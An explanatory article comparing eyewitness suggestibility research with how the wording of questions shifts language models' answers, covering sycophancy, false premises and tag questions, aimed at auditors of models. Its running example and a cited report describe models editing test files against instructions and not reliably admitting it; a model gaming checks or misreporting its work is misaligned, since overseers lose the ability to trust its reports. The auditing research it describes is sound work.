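# Eyewitness suggestibility research and the questioning of language models

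## Witnesses, models and what each can be asked

Eyewitness suggestibility is the tendency of witnesses to include information from a question or questioner in their accounts, whether or not their beliefs change. Psychologists have studied it intensively since the early 1970s, largely because courts depend on witnesses and careless questioning can distort their testimony. More recently, companies, governments and outside evaluators have begun to question large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about what they know, what they did during a task and why they did it. The psychologists' findings seem likely to help with this questioning, but few experiments have tested whether they do, so the case for applying them rests mostly on similarities between human and model results.

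Suppose a model has spent an hour repairing a program, under an instruction to leave the program's test files alone. An auditor who wants to know whether it obeyed could say, "Describe what you did, from the start of the task to the end," or ask, "Why did you edit the test files?" A witness researcher would accept the first but object to the second as a leading question, one whose wording implies an answer or, as here, takes an unproved fact for granted. If the model replies by apologising for the edit, the auditor has learned very little, because the only detail in the confession came from the auditor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has asked models about misconduct of this kind and reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that they did not reliably admit it.

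### The three stages of memory

In *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, a survey of the US population, 63% of respondents agreed that memory works like a video camera, while all 16 experts disagreed. Psychologists usually divide remembering into encoding, storage and retrieval, and none of the three resembles recording or playback.

The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) follows an imaginary witness through encoding, storage and retrieval. You are walking home late when you hear a muffled scream, and a man comes round the corner and hurries past. During encoding, your eyes take in far more than you attend to, so only some features of his face enter short-term memory, which holds little and loses it easily. Some of those features then settle into long-term memory. Storage is the time before anyone asks you about him, when new experiences keep changing what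 you have stored. Retrieval comes when the police show you a lineup. One man's high brow and sharp cheekbones remind you of that night, you compare his face with the one you remember, and at some point the match seems good enough for you to say so.

Suggestion can affect a memory when it is formed, stored or retrieved. A person who has just heard that a street is dangerous may see a man hurrying for a bus as a threat. While the memory is stored, a newspaper report or another witness can supply a detail that the person later believes they saw. Psychologists call this a failure of source monitoring, the process of judging where a remembered item came from. When the person is asked to recall the event, the question itself can supply the detail.

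A single question can also distort both a witness's immediate answer and their later reports. In *The history of an idea*, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) describe a 1974 experiment in which people watched films of car accidents and then estimated the cars' speed. Those who heard "smashed" in the question gave higher estimates than those who heard "hit". A week later, they were also more likely to report broken glass, though there had been none. The drop in accuracy after exposure to false information about an event is called the misinformation effect.

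### Honest reports and accurate reports

Nobody in that experiment had a reason to lie about the glass. An honest report matches what the speaker believes, and an accurate report matches the facts. The typical suggestible witness is honest but inaccurate, because memories change, as *Identifying the Culprit* puts it, "unknown to the individual". A report can also be dishonest but accurate. Suppose a man remembers a green getaway car but says it was blue to protect a friend. If his memory is wrong and the car was blue, his report is accurate even though he meant to lie. An interviewer who looks only for signs of deceit may catch him but will miss a witness who sincerely but wrongly remembers broken glass.

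Researchers who test language models also distinguish lying from being mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) records what a model states under pressure to lie and uses a separate prompt to elicit its belief. It counts a lie when the statement contradicts the belief, and an inaccuracy when the belief contradicts the facts. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest.

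But the "belief" is itself an answer to a prompt, and different wording might have produced a different answer. The model may also have no belief at all. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a widely used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to have made something up than to have learned something false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that honesty is "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true. A psychologist can normally assume that the witness believes something about the car, but an evaluator has to establish that a model has a belief before it makes sense to call the model honest.

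### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers, fixed by training, that hold what the model has learned. The context is the text the model has when it answers, including the earlier conversation.

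A misleading question can affect everything a model writes afterwards in the same conversation. But an ordinary conversation does not alter the model's weights, so the evaluator can remove the effect by opening a fresh context, a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier questioning. A police officer cannot do this with a witness. Some products carry notes from one conversation to the next, in which case a new conversation is not really a fresh context.

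The software usually picks the next token partly by chance. Suppose that after the question "Did you edit the test files?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. If the software always takes the most likely token, the answer is "Yes" every time. If it samples, the answer is "No" in about four runs out of ten. A setting called temperature (T) controls how much chance affects the choice. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "Yes" rises to about 69%, and at 2 it falls to about 55%. An auditor who asks once sees only one sample, and getting the opposite answer the second time is not, by itself, evidence that the question had any influence.

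A model's weights come mostly from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. After pretraining, the model can continue documents but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which is a plausible source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user appears to think or want.

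There is some evidence that the later training makes models responsive to a user's tone. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) presented the same 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job offer, to models from four open training pipelines, before and after that training. Whether the user's sentence ended in "maybe?" or "right?" made no detectable difference to how often the models agreed before the training, but changed the rate of agreement by 10 to 28 percentage points afterwards.

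A question can also influence a model's answer without sycophancy. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) imagine a model that has never learned who Kang Ji-hwan is. It might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990. The two figures cannot both be right, but the model need not be trying to please the questioner. Because it has almost no information about him, it treats the mere appearance of a date in the question as evidence for that date, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin think may not be strictly irrational. They tested the idea with a small open model on 1,000 trivia questions, adding up its confidence across up to ten rival answers to each. The total was higher, on average, for questions the model had answered wrongly.

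According to Loftus and colleagues, people are similarly more likely to accept false information after a long delay, when their original memory has weakened and the mismatch is harder to notice. This resemblance does not prove a common mechanism, but in both cases an auditor can expect a question to do the most harm when the person or model has the least information to draw on.

### Four things a model can report on

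A witness to a street crime reports on a nearby event. A model may be asked about four things, which differ in what corresponds to that event and in whether there is ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the correct answer.

| Object of the question | Example | What plays the part of the event | Record to check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts learned in training | "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" | The texts in the training data | Reference works; sometimes the training data |
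| Events in the context | "Did you edit the test files?" | The conversation and the actions in it | Usually a full log |
| Dispositions | "Would you break a rule to finish a task?" | A pattern across many runs | None until someone runs the tests |
| Internal processes | "Did my hint change your answer?" | The computation behind the answer | Numbers that researchers can only partly interpret |

Questions about learned facts are more like exam questions than testimony, and the answers are easy to mark. A researcher writing in Stuff (2026) describes a trial of five leading models on 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. Each model generated true and false statements about a work and then, in a separate interaction, tried to tell which were which. The researchers then nudged the models, for instance with a user's remark about loving a scene that does not exist. Models sometimes accepted statements they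 had earlier judged false. Because the trial recorded those earlier judgments, the researchers could distinguish this from ignorance.

Finding out what a model was trained on is harder, since most developers keep their training data private. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, avoided this problem by using models with a known training corpus. They took 1,000 people from Wikipedia pages in the corpus and made up 1,000 more by joining halves of real names. They asked the models who each person was in several ways and measured how similar the answers were, without relying on a model's own report of whether it had seen the name. They expected a model with real knowledge of a person to repeat the same facts. Their best method, which shuffled the order of the clues, correctly classified 93% of the names in a held-out test set.

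Auditors are in the strongest position when they ask a model about events in its context. A crime is over by the time anyone asks about it, but the model's "event" is normally still there, word for word, unless software has trimmed or summarised a long conversation. A false answer is then hard to blame on fading memory. The auditor can also have the log. AISI could see what its models had failed to mention because it had the full sequence of their reasoning and actions.

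A model asked about its dispositions has no single event to remember, so its answer is a prediction about its behaviour. Researchers can check it by putting the model in the situation many times and counting how often it behaves as predicted. A questionnaire is easier to run but gives much weaker evidence. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study that gave models a standard personality survey. The models could identify the kind of survey from a handful of questions, and their answers showed the same bias toward looking good that social scientists find in human respondents.

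Answers about a model's internal processes are the hardest to check. Someone with full access to a model can save every number it computes, which is far more than anyone can do with a brain, but researchers can so far interpret only part of what they save. It is also unclear how much of this computation a model can report on. When the auditor asks "Why did you edit the test files?", the log can establish whether the model edited them, but it may contain no reliable evidence of why.

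### Who has drawn the comparison

In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) proposed replacing "hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident falsehoods, with six terms from psychology. They found the word misleading because in people it means perceiving something that is not there. One of the six terms was suggestibility, from the psychologist Daniel Schacter's list of the seven "sins" of memory. They defined a model's suggestibility as including false or misleading information from the user's prompt in its response.

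In their example, Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, correctly worked out that twice the derivative of 3x² is 12x. They then asked whether the answer was incorrect and gave a reason for doubting it, and Bard withdrew the right answer and produced a wrong one. They suspect that the cause is training that rewards pleasing responses. One conversation proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does. "Suggestibility" is also Schacter's term for a distortion of memory, and Bard's weights were presumably the same after the exchange as before it, so the example documents only a changed answer.

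Other researchers have since given "suggestibility" different meanings. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use it for the extra confidence a claim gains by appearing in the context. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) uses it for how readily a model follows critiques, including incorrect ones, and gives GPT-5 a score of 74% on a task where the model was right 81.6% of the time unaided. Suggestibility scores from different papers are therefore not comparable. Zhu and Yang borrowed questioning methods rather than the term. Following police guidance to interview witnesses separately, they ran one model at several temperatures and treated each setting as another witness. They also swapped a true clue for a false one, an idea they took from a controversial style of interrogation that uses false evidence.

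Running a classic witness experiment on a model is rarer. In *Loftus & Palmer 2.0*, Stehlík (2025) gave two OpenAI models a photograph of a crash, asked the 1974 question about the speed of the cars, and partially replicated the original result. The photograph was part of the prompt, so the models had nothing to remember, and Stehlík attributes the result more to context than to memory.

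## How the wording of a question moves the answer

The crash question that Stehlík put to two models comes from two experiments in Loftus and Palmer's *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). Loftus and Palmer changed only one word of a question and compared the answers. Researchers have since done the same with language models, mostly in 2025 and 2026, and their results are less clear-cut than the human ones.

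### Verbs and articles

In the first experiment, 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, they described the accident in their own words and then answered a list of questions. One question asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. For four of the five groups, Loftus and Palmer replaced "hit" with another verb.

| Verb in the question | Mean speed estimate (mph) |
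|---|---|
| Contacted | 31.8 |
| Hit | 34.0 |
| Bumped | 38.1 |
| Collided | 39.3 |
| Smashed | 40.8 |

Each group had only nine students, but the 9 mph difference between the average estimates for "smashed" and "contacted" is large compared with the effect of the cars' real speed. Four of the films showed staged crashes at 20, 30, 40 and 40 mph, and the average estimates were 37.7, 36.2, 39.7 and 36.1 mph. The students could barely tell 20 mph from 40, so what they had seen did little to limit the verb's effect.

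The second experiment showed 150 students a single film with a four-second crash. Fifty read a question about the cars' speed with the verb "smashed", fifty read it with "hit", and fifty got no question about speed. Estimates averaged 10.46 mph after "smashed" and 8.00 mph after "hit". A week later the students answered ten more questions, including whether they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said they had, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those who got no speed question. So "hit" made almost no difference, and even after "smashed" about two in three students answered correctly. Loftus and Palmer proposed that the verb had altered the memory itself. But a witness unsure whether a car was going 30 or 40 mph may simply use the verb as a hint. The next section covers how to tell these two explanations apart.

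Loftus and Zanni (1975) made an even smaller change. As Loftus (1975) describes it, 100 students watched a film of a multiple-car accident and filled in a 22-item questionnaire. Six of the items tested the effect of wording, three about things in the film and three about things that were not. Half the students read questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half "Did you see the broken headlight?" Those who read "the" were more likely to report things that had never appeared, and less likely to say they didn't know.

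### Leading questions that did no harm

Two online cross-examination experiments from 2022 gave a different result. Participants watched a series of pictures in which a woman steals things from a university department, then answered 20 simple questions about what they had seen. Three to five days later they answered again, but many of the questions now imitated a courtroom lawyer's. A leading question might be a firm statement that some lockers were purple, followed by "isn't it?"

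In the first experiment, half of the suggestions were true and half were false. Participants got 73% of the simple questions right. On leading questions, they got 80% right when the suggestion was true and 73% when it was false, so false suggestions did not lower accuracy compared with simple questions. Accuracy did fall on negative questions such as "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?", and it fell again or stayed low with a second "not". Participants took longer to answer these questions, and the few who explained their answers were right more often than the rest. Some who only picked yes or no probably remembered the lockers but could not work out which word to choose.

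In the second experiment, with 352 people, accuracy was higher on leading questions than on simple ones. But every suggestion was false this time, so the right answer to every leading question was "no." A participant who said "no" whenever in doubt would have scored well on those questions without remembering much.

The experimenters propose that the first round of questions had strengthened people's memories before the suggestions came. This is plausible, though Loftus and Palmer's students had also described the accident before they read the critical verb. The difference may be that nobody had asked those students about broken glass, whereas the first test on the theft covered the same details that the later questions were meant to change. Even in people, leading questions can reduce accuracy but do not always do so.

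### False premises

The phrase "the broken headlight" carries what linguists call a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. One test for a presupposition is whether it remains when the sentence is negated. "I saw the broken headlight" and "I didn't see the broken headlight" both assume that there was a broken headlight. The auditor's question from the previous section, "Why did you edit the test files?", likewise presupposes the edit, so any direct answer concedes it.

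Models often fail to challenge false presuppositions in questions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models on queries about health, science and general knowledge that presupposed claims with varying force. Reasoning models, which generate working before the answer and so can examine the premise, were 2 to 11% more accurate than the others, but they still failed to challenge between 26 and 42% of the false presuppositions. Their answers also still varied with how strongly the query expressed the presupposition.

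A command can carry a premise too. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Kümpel and Warstadt (2026) gave 18 open models false claims in many grammatical forms and measured how far the models followed them. Imperatives such as "Don't forget that the capital of France is London" were among the most persuasive. "Forget that" presupposes that the claim after it is true, much as "the headlight" presupposes that there was a headlight. Larger models followed the false claims less than smaller ones, though the largest had only 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

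*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that tests of this kind contain far more false premises than real users' questions do. The usual way to keep a model from accepting false premises is to have it list a question's presuppositions and check each one, but if the checking is weak, it makes the answers to ordinary questions worse. A benchmark made up entirely of false premises would not reveal this, because a model that objected to everything would get full marks, just as a witness in the second cross-examination experiment could have done by saying "no" to every leading question. An auditor testing whether a model will correct a false accusation about the test files therefore also needs some runs in which the accusation is true.

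### "Right?" and "maybe?"

A tag question is a statement that ends with a short request for confirmation, such as "isn't it?" or "right?" The previous section used Parikh's work on tags to compare models before and after their later training. The main experiment in that work is much larger, covering 106 models from more than twenty vendors.

The experiment uses the same 20 personal decisions. Each has two defensible options, such as Luna or Willow for a cat's name, and the model must reply with only "yes" or "no". Parikh asks about each option in three ways: as a neutral question, with "right?" and with "maybe?" Averaging the answers for both options cancels the model's preference between them, since a model that prefers Luna will say yes more often to Luna and less often to Willow.

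Parikh then calculates two differences, where P is the probability that the model says yes:

- Tag effect = P(yes, given "right?") − P(yes, given the neutral question)
- Confidence gap = P(yes, given "maybe?") − P(yes, given "right?")

A positive tag effect means asking for confirmation makes agreement more likely. A positive confidence gap means the model agrees more with a user who sounds unsure. Parikh ran everything in three wordings to find out whether the results depended on one phrasing. The table gives averages over all 106 models, or 103 for the wording that names both options. The tag effect and confidence gap are in percentage points.

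| Wording | Neutral question | Yes to neutral | Yes to "right?" | Yes to "maybe?" | Tag effect | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% | −7.1 | +27.3 |
| Both named | "Luna or Willow. Is Luna the better choice?" | 31% | 29% | 59% | −1.4 | +29.6 |
| Sufficiency | "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | −17.0 | +20.6 |

The confidence gap is the most consistent result. In the implicit wording, "maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than "right?". The gap was positive in 103 of the 106 models and within three points of zero in the other three.

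Some of this gap comes from what the questions mean. A model can take "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" to ask whether Luna might be the better choice, and the sensible answer is yes whichever cat is named. The sufficiency wording is less open to this reading, because "Should I go with Luna?" and "I should go with Luna, maybe?" ask nearly the same thing. The gap was smaller with that wording, but it was still 20.6 points. Most of it came from "right?", which lowered agreement by 17 points, while "maybe?" raised it by less than 4.

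The effect of "right?" also changed across model generations, at least in the implicit wording. In OpenAI's family, it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. In Anthropic's, it raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku but lowered it by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five of the six families that Parikh followed, all except DeepSeek's, reversed in this way. The change was not steady, since "right?" lowered agreement by 15 points in Claude Opus 5 but by 42 in the older Opus 4.6. Across the panel, 35 models agreed significantly less after "right?" and 8 significantly more.

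To test whether newer models have learned to distrust leading questions, Parikh had the user state a preference without a tag: "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" This wording shows at least as plainly which answer the user wants. On average, it raised agreement by 24 points compared with the neutral question, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. The model GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less after "right?" and 48 points more after "I've settled on it". The tag "correct?" had nearly the same effect as "right?" in each model. These models seem to respond to the form of the request rather than to pressure from the user. Parikh thinks their training may have included requests in this form, but the experiment cannot establish that, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

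The extra "no" answers are also hard to interpret. In a sample of replies longer than one word, 47 opened with "no", and a coder judged 24 of those to be refusals or some version of "it depends". A model that says "no" after "right?" may only be declining to choose, for example between two possible names for a stranger's cat. Parikh therefore draws conclusions only from the rate of agreement.

### Why the neutral question matters

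The tag effect is the percentage of yes answers to questions ending in "right?" minus the percentage for neutral questions, so it depends on the wording of both. If a model says yes to 50% of neutral questions and 44% of tagged ones, the tag effect is −6 points. If rewording the neutral question lowered its yes rate to 30% and the tagged rate stayed at 44%, the tag effect would become +14. If the tagged rate also fell by 20 points, to 24%, the tag effect would remain at −6.

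Parikh found that when a new wording raised or lowered a model's agreement with the neutral question by 10 points, its agreement after "right?" moved the same way by about 6. In the example, agreement after "right?" would fall by 12 points, to 32%, and the tag effect would be +2, so the model would look slightly sycophantic instead of slightly resistant.

The neutral rates differ between wordings. When the question named both options, models more often answered no for each, apparently declining to rank two matters of taste. "Should I go with Luna?" requires no ranking, so a model can answer yes for both names. These differences in neutral rates account for most of the difference between the three tag effects in the table, and they also explain why the trend across generations is clear in only one wording. With both options named, the correlation between release order and the tag effect is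 weaker and depends heavily on OpenAI's models. In the sufficiency wording, both old and new models tended to agree less after "right?"

If the neutral rate is already near 0 or 100%, adding "right?" also can't move it much further in that direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes to only 2% of the neutral questions that named both options, so "right?" could hardly lower the rate. With "Should I go with Luna?" it answered yes to 59%, and "right?" lowered that to 8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo already answered yes to 91% of neutral questions in the implicit wording, which left little room for an increase. When Parikh named both options, the model's neutral rate was 56%, and "right?" raised it to 85%.

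Loftus and Palmer's experiment avoids this difficulty because it compared verbs with one another and, for the question about broken glass, also with people who had not been asked about speed. Parikh recommends a similar approach. The confidence gap compares two sentences that differ by one word, so it needs no neutral question, and comparisons between models are safe as long as every model gets the same wording. A claim that a model is "resistant to leading questions" can't be interpreted unless the neutral question is given with it.

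### Stating an opinion

Most users who influence a model's answer probably do so by saying what they think. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared questions with statements of the same claim, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" and "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". They made ten other versions of each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, varying how certain the user sounded, whether the opinion belonged to "I" or "the user", and whether it affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered in 150 to 200 words. Two models graded the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and three other signs of sycophancy.

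Graders scored answers to the questions close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to the other versions 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy rose as the wording went from a plain statement to a belief ("I believe") to a conviction ("I am convinced"), and it was somewhat higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

A second experiment partly answers the objection that the questions were bound to score low because they contained no opinion to agree with. Dubois and colleagues told the model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering. Sycophancy fell even though the statement was still in the model's context, and it fell further than when they simply told the model not to be sycophantic. It fell most when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model never saw the original statement. Police forces have no equivalent of this method, but an auditor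 could easily use it. However, the experiments used single exchanges on artificial prompts without a correct answer, as the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in its summary of *Ask Don't Tell*.

A user's opinion can measurably lower a model's accuracy on questions that have a correct answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, presenting each question alone, with a correct user opinion, and with an incorrect one. They worded the opinions in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate when the opinion was correct and least accurate when it was incorrect. Larger models were less likely to abandon a right answer for the user's wrong one, but were no better at recovering from their own mistakes.

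How the user claimed authority made little difference. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points between self-declared experts and non-experts, or between a user who would be evaluating the response and one who always trusted AI. An opinion the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence. The framing "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had by far the most, cutting accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong.

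Seo and colleagues attribute the 29-point drop to unity, the suggestion that user and model share an opinion. At least part of the drop has a simpler explanation. The prompt states what "we" think and then asks what "we" think, so X is a good answer to the question as written. They also tested "We think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?", which removes this ambiguity. The drop from that version was at most 16 points, since the second-largest drop in the experiment was 16 points, from citing an unnamed expert. The word "we" may have some influence on a model, but much of the 29-point drop could come from the model answering the question as written.

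These results seem to clash with Parikh's. Dubois and colleagues found that models agreed more when the user was surer, and Seo and colleagues found that doubt weakened an opinion's influence, but Parikh found that "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" The likeliest explanation is that a stated opinion affects models differently from a tag that asks for confirmation, as Parikh's own "I've settled on Luna" also suggests.

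Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) provide further support in *SWAY*, which varied both the user's certainty and the grammar. They appended a hint in one direction or the other to 500 items from each of three datasets, covering moral judgments, preferences between two answers, and debate questions. Their score S is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between how often the model takes a given position when the hint favours it and how often it does so when the hint opposes it. A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model took the position ten times as often when the hint favoured it as when the hint opposed it.

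Across the six models, S generally rose with the user's certainty. Commands had the strongest and most consistent effect, which agrees with Kümpel and Warstadt's result. On the preference task, the score for Meta's Llama 4 Scout under commands rose from 0.28 with a tentative hint to 1.83 with a certain one, or from a ratio of about 2 to nearly 70. Tagged statements were the least predictable. With these, more certainty lowered Llama's score on the preference task, while the score for Google's Gemma 3 on debate questions peaked at medium certainty. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.97 when the hint was a question that expressed high certainty, meaning that it took a position roughly a tenth as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it.

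A model's answer depends on the user's hint even when the model contradicts the user. A test that counted only agreement would not detect this.

An average can hide this dependence on wording. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models the same social situations in eight versions, including neutral, confident, hedged, reassurance-seeking and distressed ones. For each situation, they calculated the share of the 28 possible pairs of versions in which one answer was sycophantic and the other was not. The score is 7 out of 28, or 0.25, if one answer differs from the other seven, and 16 out of 28, or 0.57, if the answers split four and four. A model that sides with the user in all eight versions scores zero, because the score measures only whether its sycophancy varies with the wording.

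Huang and colleagues report the sycophancy rate under the neutral version separately, and the two measures ranked models differently. Requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often increased sycophancy. These all occurred within a single turn, and a later section covers pressure that builds up over a conversation.

### Saying yes and saying no

People tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in size and tests whether language models share it.

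Braun gave five models nine classification tasks on legal texts. The neutral form of each question offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other forms were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A model inclined to agree would accept the first option more often when it appeared in a yes-or-no question. In English, all five accepted it less often. Depending on the model, they answered "no" to the plain yes-or-no question 31 to 203% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral form. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun concluded that, in English, models are biased toward the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

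Braun's counts allow a different reading of the second half of that conclusion. In the neutral form, GPT-4o chose the first option in 2,129 of 3,394 English cases. It accepted that option only 1,417 times by answering "yes" to "Do you agree?" and 1,476 times by answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" The other four models also accepted the option far less often in the "disagree" form than in the neutral form. A simple preference for the word "no" would have had the opposite effect, because "no" means acceptance in the "disagree" form. Both yes-or-no forms shifted the models away from the claim in the question, which would be closer to the opposite of acquiescence than Braun allows.

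Parikh also points out that Braun always asked about the same option and so could not separate a preference for a word from a tendency to agree. To check for this, Parikh's own experiment replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B on 102 models, with each letter meaning "yes" half the time. Nearly all the models that had clearly agreed less after "right?" still did. But among the models that had agreed more, most of the extra agreement disappeared. In Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, the effect of adding "right?" shrank from +24 points to +6. Some models, then, had been saying "yes" out of habit, which Braun's result would not lead anyone to expect.

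People and models may both have trouble with negatives. The four open models in Braun's study accepted the first option much less often when asked "Do you disagree?" than when asked "Do you agree?", although a consistent answerer would accept it equally often. The cross-examined witnesses had similar trouble with "Is it not right that...?" GPT-4o's totals hardly differed between the two forms, so the problem may well be smaller in more capable models, but avoiding negatives has no downside for an auditor in any case.

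### How far the human results predict the model results

Rewording a question without adding evidence can change the answers of both eyewitnesses and language models. This effect has shown up in well over a hundred models, on matters of taste, moral judgments and plain facts.

The direction of a wording effect in people does not reliably carry over to language models. People lean toward agreeing with a statement, whereas Braun's models leaned toward disagreeing. In the witness experiments, a more forceful word moved answers further toward what it implied, but most newer models agree less with a confident "right?" than with a hesitant "maybe?" Stehlík's rerun of the crash question, which ran each verb 100 times on GPT-5.1, only partly matched the original results. "Smashed" and "collided" produced slightly higher estimates than "hit" and "contacted", as in 1974, but "bumped" produced the lowest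 of all, although Loftus and Palmer's students had placed it well above "hit". Stehlík's explanation, that "bumped" suggests a knock in a car park, is reasonable, but the rerun used one photograph and two models, so it is only an illustration.

The effect varies too much between models to assume a typical size. In the implicit wording alone, "right?" changed agreement by between −42 points, in Claude Opus 4.6, and +32 points, in the open model MythoMax. The effect therefore has to be measured separately for each model, and probably for each kind of question. The experiments covered opinions, decisions and general knowledge. It is reasonable to assume that answers about a model's own actions are just as sensitive, but the experiments did not test this.

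The auditor with the test files can easily guard against wording effects by adapting Parikh's counterbalancing and Bhalla and Gligorić's opposed hints. The auditor can ask "Did you edit the test files?" in some fresh contexts and "Did you leave the test files alone?" in others, supplying the same record of the task each time and repeating each question enough to average out chance. If the model mostly says yes to both, the wording is determining at least one of the answers.

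## Misleading information: a changed belief or only a changed answer

The verb "smashed" may have changed what Loftus and Palmer's students remembered, or it may only have given them a hint about how to answer. The difference matters to interviewers because better questions can recover a memory that is hard to reach but not one that is gone. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s, and evaluators can use some of their tests on language models.

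### The three-stage experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one design, in which people witness an event, receive an account of it that contains a false detail, and then take a memory test. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides of a red Datsun that reaches an intersection, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the intersection and the rest saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign" or, in the other version, at the yield sign. For about half the students, the question named the sign they had not seen. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before from each pair.

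Students whose question named the right sign chose the correct slide 75% of the time, compared with 41% for those whose question named the wrong one. Guessing would have given 50%, so the misled students did worse than people with no memory of the sign. The 34-point gap overstates the harm from the misleading question, because naming the right sign also improves accuracy. Another experiment, with 90 students, included a group whose question mentioned only "the intersection".

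| Sign named in the question | Chose the correct slide |
|---|---|
| The right sign | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| No sign | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| The wrong sign | 13 of 30 (43%) |

Compared with no sign, the wrong sign cost about 20 points.

An experiment with 648 students varied the timing of the misleading question and the final test. Most students took the test between 20 minutes and a week after seeing the slides. Of those who got the misleading question straight after the slides, 46% later chose correctly, compared with 31.5% of those who got it just before the test. Students who read nothing about a sign were up to 87% correct immediately after the slides but were guessing within two days. Loftus, Miller and Burns concluded that a weaker memory is easier to alter.

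The misinformation effect is well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies with 59,079 participants and finds a substantial average effect of about 0.74 standard deviations. The size varies so much between studies that the review suggests treating the effect as a group of related phenomena.

### Four explanations

Suppose a student saw a yield sign, read about a stop sign and then chose the stop sign. At least four explanations are possible.

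| Explanation | The memory of the yield sign | Is the false report honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Gone, replaced by the stop sign | Yes |
| Blocked retrieval | Still stored, but the stop sign comes to mind first | Yes |
| Source confusion | Possibly intact, but the student thinks the stop sign was in the slides | Yes |
| Guessing or compliance | Never formed, or intact and ignored | A guess may be; compliance is not |

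Loftus, Miller and Burns considered whether misled students were only giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. At the end of the experiment with 90 students, they explained its purpose and asked which sign each student had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had picked the wrong slide, only two said they had seen the right sign and read about the other one. This counts against the idea that most of the 17 were complying, but the group was small, and admitting compliance meant contradicting a choice they had just made.

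They also checked whether people notice the sign. Another 90 people saw the slides and immediately filled in a sketch of the scene. Overall, 45% drew or named the correct sign, and more than half did so when the sketch already had a car near the intersection. Many people had therefore stored the sign, but quite possibly a large minority had not, which would leave them no memory for the question to distort.

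### The hammer and the wrench

McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) based their objection on people who don't remember the original detail. In a hypothetical experiment, people see slides of a burglar with a hammer, then read an account that mentions a wrench. A control group reads an account that mentions no tool. If 40% of the control group remember the hammer and the other 60% guess between hammer and wrench, half of the guessers will be right, so the group will score 70%.

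Now suppose the false account doesn't damage anyone's memory. The same 40% remember the hammer. Of the 60% who don't, half recall reading about a wrench and sensibly choose it, and the other half guess. The misled group scores 40 + 15 = 55%, a 15-point misinformation effect without any memory loss. If everyone who had forgotten the hammer chose the wrench, the score would be 40%, almost exactly what Loftus, Miller and Burns found.

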